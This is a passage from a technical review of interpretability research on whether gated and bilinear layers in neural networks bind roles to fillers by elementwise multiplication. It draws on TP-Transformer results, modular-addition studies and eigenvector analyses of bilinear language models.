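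The conversion raised the loss by about 0.05, and so raised perplexity by about 5%. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. TinyLlama's original training used 3 trillion tokens, so the conversion took about 0.013% as much data. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule, and expected that a better schedule or longer training would reduce the loss further.

The TinyLlama result suggests that a bilinear feed-forward layer can be obtained without training from scratch, at least for a model of TinyLlama's size and if a small loss in quality is acceptable. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* says that training from scratch is required.

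However, lowering β also lets units that were almost shut affect the output. A unit with a gate value of −6, for example, multiplies its up value by −0.015 at β = 1 and by −3 at β = 0. Further training has to compensate for this, and the converted model may then compute its answers differently. Finding role-filler products in its weights would therefore not prove that the original SwiGLU model used them.

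A bilinear layer without biases also gives the same output for x and −x, and it can respond only to pairs of features. Pearce and colleagues note that adding constant vectors b and c removes this restriction:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx + b ⊙ c.

The two middle terms respond to single features. In practice, training often failed to make good use of the constants, and leaving them out did not harm the language models.

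### Why a product can help without binding

Multiplication may simply make networks easier to train. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, analyse this with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. For two-layer networks with random initial weights, they show that adding a gate changes the kernel between inputs x and x′ from K to approximately

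K × (x·x′)/d.

For random inputs of typical length, x·x/d is close to 1, so each example's effect on itself hardly changes, but its effect on other examples shrinks. If two examples have gradients with a cosine of 0.5 and inputs with a cosine of 0.4, the gated network's gradients have a cosine of 0.2. Training on one example then interferes less with the other. The same multiplication of similarities separates stored keys in a bilinear memory.

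The number of training steps grows with the kernel's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. For n random training examples, Lyu and colleagues find that gating with ReLU reduces this ratio from order n/d to order n/d². They also measured lower condition numbers when they used gated layers in GPT-2 and a vision transformer. In small networks, the ungated version often learned faster at first, but the gated one later overtook it. At the same training loss, gated and ungated models had nearly the same gap between training and test loss, so gating sped up learning rather than improving generalisation.

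The theory assumes very wide networks whose kernel barely changes during training, so it cannot fully explain the behaviour of large language models, which learn new features. But the advantage it predicts exists at initialisation, before any projection could have learned to extract a role or a filler.

Squared ReLU gives another reason for caution. It computes max(0, g)², which is what a ReGLU unit computes if its gate and up projections are identical, so there is no separate role and filler within the unit. Such a product can evidently still be useful. In a 75-million-parameter mixture-of-experts model, *ParGLU* reports a loss of 3.048 for squared ReLU and 3.064 for SwiGLU, though a mixture with three quarters of the width budget in SwiGLU units did best, at 3.019. These were single runs, and SwiGLU beat squared ReLU in the much larger models of *Training nGPT*. Several squared ReLU units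 together could also compute a product of two different projections, since 4gu = (g + u)² − (g − u)².

The comparisons are evidence that much of the gain from gated layers comes from multiplication, but not that the models use the product for binding. Detecting conjunctions, separating stored keys and speeding up training would also lower the loss, and none of these requires a later layer to recover a filler from its role.

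## Do networks bind by elementwise product when the design or the task calls for it?

Trained networks come close to binding by elementwise product when the architecture supplies the product or the task amounts to binding, but no known case is a complete example. The TP-Transformer has a role vector and an elementwise product built in, but nobody has shown that its later layers unbind the result. Recurrent networks trained on digit sequences produce vectors that a later component decodes position by position, but a tensor product describes those vectors just as well as an elementwise product does. Networks that learn modular addition compute a true binding operation but never unbind the result.

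### A transformer with role vectors

Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, built binding into attention. In ordinary attention, each head at a token position returns a weighted average of value vectors from all positions. The TP-Transformer treats this average, v̄, as the filler. The head also computes a role vector r from the vector at its own position, and multiplies the two before applying its output matrix O. Leaving out constant terms, the output is a sum over heads h:

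output = Σₕ Oₕ (v̄ₕ ⊙ rₕ).

The role r is meant to describe how a position relates to the positions it reads from. At a digit, for example, r might stand for "second argument of", and v̄ would be the vector retrieved from the division sign.

This product is in the attention layers, while the feed-forward layers remain ungated and use ReLU. The role depends on the attending position, and the filler depends on the positions it attends to. For fixed attention weights, this is a bilinear layer with two separate inputs, so it avoids the unwanted self-products of an ordinary bilinear layer unless a head attends to its own position.

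Each head has 64 entries, so a full tensor product would take 4,096 numbers per head. Schlag and colleagues could not afford to train that, and vectors small enough to make it affordable were too small for the task. They also argue that the diagonal is the best compression available. Suppose a head may keep only 64 numbers from the full table of products. Pick 64 filler directions and 64 role directions, pair them up, and keep the product of the two measurements in each pair. If M and N hold those directions as columns, the 64 numbers are

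(Mᵀv̄) ⊙ (Nᵀr).

v̄ and r are linear projections, so training can absorb M and N into the matrices that produce them, leaving an elementwise product.

The argument assumes that the directions worth keeping pair off one to one. In real data, the best 64 summaries of a table may each mix many pairs. Schlag and colleagues expected the full tensor product to perform better once computers could handle it.

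### Which fraction did it come from?

Their case for adding a product at all is a version of the superposition catastrophe. Take the expression (a/b)/(c/d), and suppose that in one layer the position of a reads from b, and the position of c reads from d. In the next layer, another position e reads equally from a and c. In a stripped-down transformer with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, e receives, apart from constant factors and a final linear map,

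a + c + T(b) + T(d),

where T is the linear map that the first attention layer applies to whatever it retrieves. The expression (a/d)/(c/b) gives the same sum, so e cannot tell the two apart. With role vectors, the last two terms become O(Vb ⊙ r_a) + O(Vd ⊙ r_c), where V is the value matrix. Exchanging b and d now changes the result, provided that the roles at a and c differ.

The argument is sound for the stripped-down network, but real transformers have a feed-forward layer between the two attention steps. After the first step, the vector at a's position is a + T(b), which contains nothing from c or d. A bilinear layer could then multiply a by T(b) before anything mixes the two fractions. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary transformer could resolve the ambiguity with suitable nonlinear maps or extra heads, but doubt that it would do so cleanly.

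### What the product gained

They trained their models on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 kinds of school and university problems written as text. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right. In the table, "interpolation" refers to new problems like those in training, and "extrapolation" to problems that go beyond them, such as ones with larger numbers or more terms. Versions B and C have smaller layers.

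| Model | Weights (millions) | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 44.2 | 86.60% | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 | 89.01% | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 | 87.53% | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 | 86.33% | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The full model gained 2.4 points on interpolation with 11% more weights. Version B removes that size advantage and still gains one point, but it does worse than the ordinary transformer on extrapolation. Version C nearly matches the ordinary transformer with about a third fewer weights, which is perhaps the better argument for the design. Schlag and colleagues do not report run-to-run variation, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

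If role vectors made the TP-Transformer's solutions more systematic, its accuracy should drop less than an ordinary transformer's between training problems and new ones. Both drop by 7.1 points. The product seems to have helped the model fit the problems, as gating does in feed-forward layers, and it could have done so without binding anything. Schlag and colleagues point out that multiplying by the role vector r lets attention compute higher-degree polynomials of its input, which could help by itself. A control that multiplied by something other than a role would be hard to define, since training alone determines what r represents.

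### Numerators and denominators

The role vectors reflect a digit's position in the expression. Schlag and colleagues took 128 arithmetic problems, collected the role vectors of one randomly chosen head in the last encoder layer, and grouped them into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters, such as one for the ones digit of a factor in the numerator and another for the ones digit of a factor in the denominator. A number in the denominator of a denominator got a numerator role, which is correct because dividing by 1/x is the same as multiplying by x.

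The clusters were interpreted by eye, on one head. The same role recurs at positions with different digits, which comes close to showing reuse, but the filler is what the head retrieves, not the digit at the position. In the attention maps that Schlag and colleagues display, digits in a denominator mostly retrieve the division sign. It is therefore still unknown whether one role multiplies many different fillers.

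In *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021), Russin, Fernandez and colleagues later examined the published models. They wrote roughly 200 problems for each of six templates, such as (x₁ + x₂)/x₃, and tested whether the vector at each operator reflects that operator's intermediate result. If the vector at "+" encodes the sum, problems with similar sums should have similar vectors at "+". They measured this with a rank correlation between distances in vector space and differences in value.

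The correlation was 0.310 for the TP-Transformer and 0.314 for the ordinary transformer. Comparing each vector with the result of a different operator in the same problem lowered the correlations to 0.122 and 0.167, respectively. Both networks evaluate the parts of an expression roughly where the operators are, although the ordinary transformer has no built-in roles.

On the dataset's mixed arithmetic problems, the published TP-Transformer scored about 83% after 1.7 million training steps, and the ordinary transformer scored about 61% after 700,000. Some of that gap may come from the longer training rather than from binding. The table gives a fairer comparison, since both models in it trained for a million steps.

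### Choosing roles from a menu

The design did not transfer directly to language. *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021) compared three summarization models: an ordinary transformer, the original TP-Transformer, and a new version in which each head picks its role from a learned dictionary of 50. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

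| Source of the texts | Transformer | Original TP-Transformer | Role dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBC news | 34.46 | 32.01 | 35.84 |
| WikiHow | 35.91 | 30.13 | 36.70 |
| Scientific papers | 38.01 | 34.68 | 38.36 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 41.22 | 40.68 | 41.01 |

The original version, which had performed best on mathematics, came last on all four. Jiang and colleagues conclude that freely varying role vectors do not suit summarization. In the dictionary version, more than 90% of the heads' choices put over 98% of their weight on a single role.

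The dictionary version differs from the original equation in two other ways that matter here. It chooses the role R from the filler F itself, so both factors come from the same vector, as they do in a gated feed-forward layer. It also adds the unbound filler back, which gives

R ⊙ F + F = (1 + R) ⊙ F.

Each role in the dictionary is a unit vector with 64 entries, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.125. Multiplying by 1 + R therefore changes most coordinates of the filler by roughly 12%. The result still resembles the filler, unlike MAP's product, which resembles neither input.

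Jiang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict linguistic properties of the next word from the decoder's vectors. In the last layer of the BBC news model, the classifiers scored 56.0 on part of speech from the roles and 73.9 from the fillers. On the type of a named entity (person, place and so on), they scored 42.2 and 76.1. The roles reflect grammar more than entity type, as intended, but the fillers contain more grammatical information than the roles do. After binding, the named-entity score was still 73.8, so binding preserves most of the filler's content.

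The original TP-Transformer therefore meets the first of the four tests for binding, separate reading, by construction, but the dictionary version meets it only in part. Preserved identity is well supported in the dictionary version. In the original, Schlag and colleagues could reconstruct a position's full vector from one head's 64 value entries with little error, but they tried this only before the multiplication. The role clusters suggest reuse. Evidence of later use is missing for both versions, because nobody changed a role vector and checked whether later layers then retrieved something else. Classifier results can't show later use, because a classifier can read information that the network ignores.

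### Bound pairs fitted to recurrent networks

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* tests whether networks with no role vectors still form internal vectors that behave like sums of bound pairs. Each network reads a sequence of up to six digits, compresses it into a single vector of 60 numbers, and writes out an answer from that vector alone.

The analysis starts from a guess about the roles, such as each digit's position counted from the right. It learns a vector for every role and every digit, binds each digit's vector to the vector for its role, adds up the bound pairs, and applies a linear map to match the network's own vector as closely as possible. It then feeds the result to the network's decoder, with no further training, and counts how many sequences the decoder outputs correctly.

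The paper compares binding operations on a network trained to reverse its input. The network itself is essentially perfect at this.

| Binding | Entries per role and filler | Roles counted from the right | Roles counted from both ends | Fitted parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensor product | 20 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 24,000 |
| Tensor product | 60 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 217,000 |
| Elementwise product | 20 | 61.7% | 38.6% | 1,500 |
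| Elementwise product | 60 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 4,600 |
| Circular convolution | 20 | 4.5% | 0.0% | 1,500 |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 96.4% | 6.6% | 4,600 |

The elementwise product probably fails at 20 entries because it is too small. A linear map from 20 numbers can cover at most 20 of the 60 dimensions of the network's vectors, whereas the tensor product of two 20-entry vectors supplies 400 numbers. At 60 entries this limit disappears, and the elementwise product does as well as the smaller tensor product with about a fifth of the parameters.

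A good fit still does not show which operation the network uses. The recurrent units do contain elementwise products in their gates, but the analysis covers only the final vector, not how the gates produced it.

The training task determined which roles appeared. For reversal, roles counted from the right gave 99% and roles counted from the left 6%. For copying, the figures were 11% and 87%. For sorting, where the original order is irrelevant, giving every digit the same role worked about as well as anything else (89%). The same held, more or less, for networks that encode English sentences. InferSent, for example, was trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, a classifier produced the same label for the imitation as for the original vector in 77% of cases with positional roles and 71% with no roles. If a language model can lower its loss without keeping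 track of who did what, there is little reason to expect binding in its weights.

These networks do well on the two tests that the TP-Transformer leaves most open. The fillers keep their identity, since the decoder recovers each digit from the shared vector. The networks also pass an intervention test, because the decoder still recovers the digits when that vector is replaced with an imitation made entirely of bound pairs. Reuse is plausible because one set of role vectors serves all ten digits. The fit does not show separate reading, because it identifies no pair of projections inside the network that multiplies a role by a filler.

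### Modular addition is a binding operation

In modular addition, the answer to a + b is the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock face with p hours. Suppose each number is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own place and 0 in the other p − 1. The circular convolution of the vectors for a and b has the entries

cₖ = Σᵢ aᵢ bₖ₋ᵢ, with the index k − i wrapping around at p.

The only nonzero term has i equal to the number a and k − i equal to the number b, so c is the one-hot vector for a + b modulo p. This circular convolution is the binding operation of Holographic Reduced Representations, and it becomes an elementwise product after a Fourier transform. A network that adds modulo p therefore has to compute, in effect, an elementwise product in the Fourier basis.

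Vector-symbolic architectures use elementwise multiplication for binding by design. In *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation*, Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues (2023) represent a number x by a vector of complex numbers on the unit circle. Each entry rotates by a fixed multiple of 360°/p when x increases by 1, where p is the modulus. Multiplying two such vectors elementwise adds their angles, so the product is the vector for the sum. If a number a has been added this way, multiplying by the vector for −a subtracts it, so unbinding is exact.

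With real numbers, each complex entry becomes a cosine and a sine. Take p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so that the answer is 2. At the lowest frequency each step is 72°, and the two numbers sit at A = 216° and B = 288°. The angle-sum formulas give

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809,

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588.

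These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. In a bilinear layer, W can supply the factors that depend on a, and V the factors that depend on b. D then adds and subtracts the products and compares the result with each candidate answer c by computing the cosine of the angle between them.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 (72° per step) | Frequency 2 (144° per step) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
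| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but the margin is small when p is large. With p = 113, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. Adding more frequencies widens the gap, because answers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another.

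### What trained networks do with it

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on this task, with p = 113. The input had 226 entries, a one-hot vector for a followed by a one-hot vector for b, so the two numbers occupied separate slots. They trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and held back the rest.

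The layer memorised the training pairs almost at once. Its accuracy on the held-back pairs stayed at chance for a while and then jumped to 100%, a delay known as grokking. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compared the functions that the layer's weights defined at different points in training. The weights kept reorganising after the jump, and the layer's set of Fourier frequencies became stable only near the end of the 100,000 steps, when the loss also stopped falling. A network's method may still be changing after it has reached perfect accuracy, which is a reason for care when inspecting the weights of a partly trained model.

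The layer's width limits how many frequencies it can handle by the method above. At three hidden units per complex product, 64 units can handle 21 of the 56 frequencies if each unit reads a with one projection and b with the other. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), trained on addition modulo 31, also relied on a small set of frequencies.

The solution itself is older than the bilinear experiment. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights for a layer that squares its hidden units, which is a bilinear layer with W = V. Each unit adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b and squares the sum:

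(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Only the cos(A + B) term is needed. The other terms are self-products and a term for the difference. Gromov gives each unit's cosines random phase shifts and requires the output phase to equal the sum of the two input phases, so over many units the cos(A + B) terms add up while the rest average out. Gradient descent found weights of the same form, with phases that cancelled the unneeded terms better than random phases did.

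The cancellation can even be exact. Since cos² + sin² = 1,

(cos A + cos B)² + (sin A − sin B)² = 2 + 2 cos(A + B).

Two squared units give a constant plus the cosine of the sum, much as squaring r + f isolates the bound pair for MAP vectors.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem of Morwani and colleagues that explains why training favours such weights. Among squaring networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, those that separate right from wrong answers by the largest margin have one frequency per unit, obey Gromov's phase rule, and use every frequency at least once. For p = 113, the theorem requires at least 448 hidden units, so it does not cover the bilinear layer with 64 units.

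Networks with no built-in product learn much the same solution. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. Every unit settled on a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11. Each unit gives a noisy answer, but the noise cancels when the units are added, which He and colleagues compare to a majority vote. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) also reports the phase rule in ReLU networks, though their input weights look more like square waves than cosines. The rule was present even in networks that failed to generalise because they were trained on wrong labels. One such network scored 0.40%, while an idealised network built from its phases scored 95.8%.

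### Addition under the four tests

Modular addition clearly passes two of the tests. If a is the role and b the filler, then for a fixed a, each b gives a different answer, so anyone who knows the role can recover the filler from the answer. The evidence for reuse is even clearer. In the experiment by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, each value of a appeared in training with about 68 values of b on average, and the layer then gave correct answers for all of the other 45 or so.

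This task does not require W and V to read different numbers. The 226-entry input allows W to read only a and V only b, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do not report whether the trained units do this. Gromov's units read both numbers and square the sum. He and colleagues add the vectors for the two numbers before the hidden layer, so their network cannot distinguish which number came first. Order doesn't matter for addition, since a + b equals b + a, but the same network could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

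The task requires only the sum, so no later component uses the layer's output. To recover b, a later component would have to multiply that output by the code for −a, as Kymn and colleagues do by design. A second task that supplied a again and required b as the output could show whether a trained network also learns this step.

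## Do the weights of bilinear language models show roles multiplied with fillers?

The weights of small bilinear language models contain products of two distinct directions, but the studies that found them did not test whether one direction is a role and the other a filler. The best-documented example multiplies negation by sentiment. This resembles a binding with a one-dimensional filler, but "conjunction" describes it better.

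### From weights to an interaction matrix

Sharkey pointed out that bilinear layers suit this kind of search because, if the input is a sum of features, the output is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. A researcher can therefore examine one pair at a time. In a ReLU layer, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once.

Pearce and colleagues built a method on this property. Pick a direction u in the layer's output, such as the direction that makes the word "swim" more likely. Hidden unit h multiplies wₕ·x by vₕ·x, where wₕ and vₕ are its rows of W and V, and adds the result to the output along its column Dₕ of the down projection. The output along u is therefore

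Σₕ (u·Dₕ)(wₕ·x)(vₕ·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₕ (u·Dₕ) wₕvₕᵀ.

Q is the interaction matrix for u. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Stacking the interaction matrices for all output coordinates gives the three-way table P from the general formula for quadratic binding, with both inputs equal to x. For a layer with d = 512 and m = 2,048, P has 134 million entries, about 43 times as many as the layer has weights, so computing Q for one direction at a time is more practical.

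Only the symmetric part of Q matters. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, replacing Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ with their average doesn't change the output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues add that, conversely, two bilinear layers that compute the same function have identical symmetrised tables, even if their W and V differ.

A search for binding should look at Q as well as at single hidden units, because two hidden units that each square a single projection can together multiply role by filler, as squared ReLU units can. Inspecting the units one by one would miss this product, but Q contains it.

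A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, …, e_d, which are directions that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factors λ₁, …, λ_d are its eigenvalues, also called its spectrum. In terms of these directions,

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + … + λ_d(e_d·x)².

The output along u is therefore a weighted sum of squared projections, with no cross-terms. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the output.

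### What a product leaves in the spectrum

Suppose that the output along u is a single product, (a·x)(b·x), where a and b have length 1 and their cosine is c. The symmetrised matrix is Q = ½(abᵀ + baᵀ). Multiplying it by a + b and by a − b gives

Q(a + b) = ((c + 1)/2)(a + b) and Q(a − b) = ((c − 1)/2)(a − b).

The two eigenvalues are therefore (c + 1)/2 and (c − 1)/2, and all the others are zero.

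| Cosine of a and b | Eigenvalues | Function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | squared detector, (a·x)² |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 | product of related directions |
| 0 | 0.5 and −0.5 | product of unrelated directions |
| −1 | 0 and −1 | squared detector with a negative sign |

A product of unrelated directions leaves an equal and opposite pair, while a squared detector leaves one value. The calculation also works in reverse. If Q has one positive eigenvalue λ₊ and one negative eigenvalue λ₋, with eigenvectors e₊ and e₋, its two factors are

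√λ₊ e₊ + √|λ₋| e₋ and √λ₊ e₊ − √|λ₋| e₋.

The function determines the two directions up to order and scale. The cosine of the angle between them is (λ₊ + λ₋)/(λ₊ − λ₋).

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on an image task with a known answer. A classifier had to output "true" if a handwritten digit resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its negative. This amounts to detecting the square of the match, which is large for both strong positive and strong negative matches. The trained bilinear layer had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector looked like the target image, and its other eigenvalues were close to zero.

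A pair of opposite eigenvalues is weaker evidence for binding than a single eigenvalue is for a squared detector. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so each hidden unit on its own has a nearly equal and opposite pair even before training. The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix are also balanced around zero. A pair is therefore evidence of binding only if its eigenvalues are much larger in magnitude than the others.

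Even a clear pair can be read in two ways, because (a·x)(b·x) equals a difference between the squares of two detectors. The same weights can be described as "role times filler" or as "much of e₊ and little of e₋". To choose between these descriptions, we need to know which directions correspond to something recognisable in the text.

### A circuit for negation

Pearce and colleagues identified such directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and name them after the text that activates them most. These autoencoders had 2,048 features and used 30 at a time.

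For input features with directions fᵢ and fⱼ, fᵢᵀQfⱼ measures their interaction, meaning how strongly their joint presence pushes the output along u. With 30 active features, the output along u is a sum of 30 self-interactions and 435 interactions between different features. Self-interactions matter for the test of separate reading because, if Q is a product of a and b, the self-interaction of a feature f is (a·f)(b·f), which is zero if only one factor responds to f.

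Pearce and colleagues studied their six-layer bilinear transformer, which was trained on the children's stories of the TinyStories dataset. In layer 4, they found two output features that respond to "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice" more likely, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". Their output directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.975. Pearce and colleagues call the first feature "not-good", although it promotes positive words, and the second "not-bad", although it promotes negative words.

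They examined the 15 strongest interactions behind the not-good feature. Input features for negation interact strongly with input features that promote negative words, and both groups have negligible self-interactions. The interaction has the opposite sign for a feature that promotes positive words. Interactions between other pairs of features had a standard deviation of only 0.004.

At "not", the input features reflect the sentiment of the words that earlier layers have made likely to come next, rather than of a word the model has already read. If those likely words are negative, the circuit pushes the prediction towards positive ones.

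The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A random symmetric matrix of this width whose entries had a standard deviation of 0.004 would have eigenvalues up to about 0.18, so these two are much larger than chance would produce. The formula above gives the two factors a cosine of −0.04/1.28, or about −0.03. The pair therefore fits a single product of two nearly orthogonal directions, with a strength of 1.28.

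The positions of the features are better explained by a product of two detectors than by a difference between them. If negation and sentiment lie along the product's two factors, each should overlap about equally with both eigenvectors, which is roughly what Pearce and colleagues describe. They also checked this without the autoencoder and found that the difference between the model's output vectors for "bad" and "good" falls within the sentiment group, and that the layer's input for "not" falls within the negation group.

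The next table shows an idealised case, in which negation and negative sentiment are exactly orthogonal unit vectors midway between the eigenvectors. Positive sentiment points in the opposite direction to negative sentiment.

| Input | Positive eigenvector | Negative eigenvector | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative sentiment alone | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Negation alone | 0.31 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
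| Negation and negative sentiment | 1.24 | 0 | 1.24 |
| Negation and positive sentiment | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |

Each input alone activates both eigenvectors, and the two contributions cancel. Together, the inputs activate only one eigenvector, and the sentiment determines which. The last row corresponds to the not-bad feature, whose output direction is nearly the opposite.

In the trained model, the two eigenvectors only approximate the not-good feature. When the feature is active, their combined output correlates with its activation at 0.66, rising to 0.76 for large activations. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variance, so more than half of the variance comes from other interactions in the layer.

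Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this negation circuit, so it shows that such products exist but not how common they are. They also report no intervention on the circuit, although they do have causal evidence for image classifiers, where adding patterns calculated from the eigenvectors to the images made the classifier misread digits.

### Conjunction or binding?

This circuit is arguably a binding. If the role is "negated" and the filler is a single signed number, the sentiment of the expected word, then the output is roughly 1.28 times negation times sentiment. A component that had access to the strength of the negation could divide by it to recover the sentiment, including its sign. The negligible self-interactions indicate that the circuit reads the role and filler separately. The same negation direction also works with several sentiment features and with both signs, which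 is a limited form of reuse.

But the circuit does not preserve the filler's identity, because "bad", "hurt" and "sad" all move the output along the same line. A single "not"-and-"bad" unit loses it for the same reason.

The circuit also replaces the sentiment instead of storing it with its role. Its output makes positive words more likely, much as an ordinary happy context would. A later layer could use a bound pair to look up what the sentence negated, but this circuit has already applied the negation. The output direction may also carry some trace of the negation, but Pearce and colleagues did not look for a later component that uses it.

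"Conjunction" is therefore a better name than "binding", though its result can be positive or negative. When the filler is one number, binding is just multiplying two numbers, so the word "binding" adds nothing.

Interaction matrices could provide a stricter test. Suppose that a group of hidden units shares one role direction a, so that wₕ = αₕa for each unit. Their joint output along any direction u is

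(a·x)(bᵤ·x), where bᵤ = Σₕ αₕ(u·Dₕ)vₕ.

Every interaction matrix for these units has the role direction a as one factor, while the other factor changes with u. A researcher could therefore factor the leading eigenvalue pairs for many output features and look for one direction that is multiplied with many different directions. If negation were a reusable role, its direction might also be multiplied with a size direction, so that "not big" favoured "small". The not-good and not-bad features cannot show whether negation is reusable, because they lie on one line and so pair negation with the same direction.

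### Attended words and current words

In a transformer, the natural candidates for role and filler are the information attention brings from other positions and the embedding of the current word. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, read products of this kind from the weights of a one-layer model with 22 million parameters, also trained on TinyStories. They looked for an earlier word A and a current word B that together make a word C more likely.

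They chose a quotation mark as C. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speaking, such as "say", "shout" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. The two factors come from separate sources, as binding requires. But these products too are conjunctions, because every pair predicts the same quotation mark, and this output does not show which verb came before.

The same paper examined the eigenvectors for the word "swim". The output direction was the vector for "swim" minus the average vector for nine other verbs, in order to remove patterns common to all verbs. One positive eigenvector responded to sentences with aquatic animals as subjects. A negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

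The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue was harder to interpret. It responded to phrases such as "love to", which often precede a verb, and to passages about putting on clothes, where "swim" can begin "swimsuit". Both responses depended on a wider context of water or a pool. *Weight-based Decomposition* treats this as a sign that one eigenvector can mix several meanings.

The eigenvectors of a product (a·x)(b·x) are a + b and a − b, so each one mixes both factors even when a and b have clear meanings. The "swim" eigenvector could therefore come from a product of an immediate phrase and a wider setting. Factoring the eigenvalue pairs would show whether it does, but the paper interprets each eigenvector separately.

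The eigenvector for aquatic animals comes closest of these examples to a grammatical role. If the layer multiplied "subject" by "fish", the response should be much weaker when the fish is the object, as in "the girl saw the fish". The paper does not report this comparison. A layer that only detected fish near the expected verb could produce the same top examples.

### Larger models and low rank

To find out whether other features have equally simple interaction matrices, Pearce and colleagues examined the six-layer model and two larger ones trained on web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million. In each model, they took a layer about two thirds of the way through and approximated every output feature with its leading eigenvectors.

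On inputs where a feature is active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's true activation, and additional eigenvectors raised it steadily. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75 on these inputs. Correlations are generally lower for inactive features, where many small interactions dominate.

Low rank makes the weights easier to read, but these correlations do not distinguish products from squared detectors. If a feature is a pure product of two independent, normally distributed projections, its correlation with the term for the positive eigenvector alone is about 0.94 on inputs where the product is positive. The negative eigenvector mainly keeps the output low on other inputs, which the published figures leave out. Even a feature that one eigenvector approximates very well could therefore be a product of two unrelated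 directions. The two largest eigenvalues of each feature would help distinguish these cases, but the paper gives them only for the negation circuit.

The result also depends on the autoencoder. For one layer of the 16-layer model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
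| Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The language model's weights were the same throughout, so the whole increase came from a better choice of output directions. The shortest run alone would have suggested that the interactions were mostly high-rank, even though its reconstruction error was nearly as good as that of the longer runs. The simpler interactions after longer training are encouraging because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, without access to the layer's weights.

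Pearce and colleagues also acknowledge that in deep models the method needs output features from an autoencoder, which depend on a dataset, so the analysis does not rest on weights alone. They note too that the eigenvectors of one matrix must be perpendicular and are not guaranteed to have a single meaning each. Requiring perpendicular eigenvectors matters for binding because trained role and filler directions may well overlap. The factors of an eigenvalue pair can have any angle between them, but with several pairs the factorisation is no longer unique, because a sum of two products can usually be rewritten as a sum of two different products.

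### Two layers or more

A single interaction matrix can't show that a model unbinds a filler, because unbinding in multiply-add-permute computes r ⊙ (r ⊙ f), a product of three factors, and one bilinear layer multiplies only two. The test of later use therefore needs at least two layers, where the second multiplies the first layer's output by a role that is still in the residual stream.

*Weight-based Decomposition* analyses a two-layer image classifier by working backwards. It computes the eigenvectors for a digit in the second layer, then uses each of them as an output direction for the first layer. The number of eigenvectors therefore multiplies with each layer. With a width of 300, two layers give 90,000 eigenvectors for each digit, so the method as it stands does not scale to large models.

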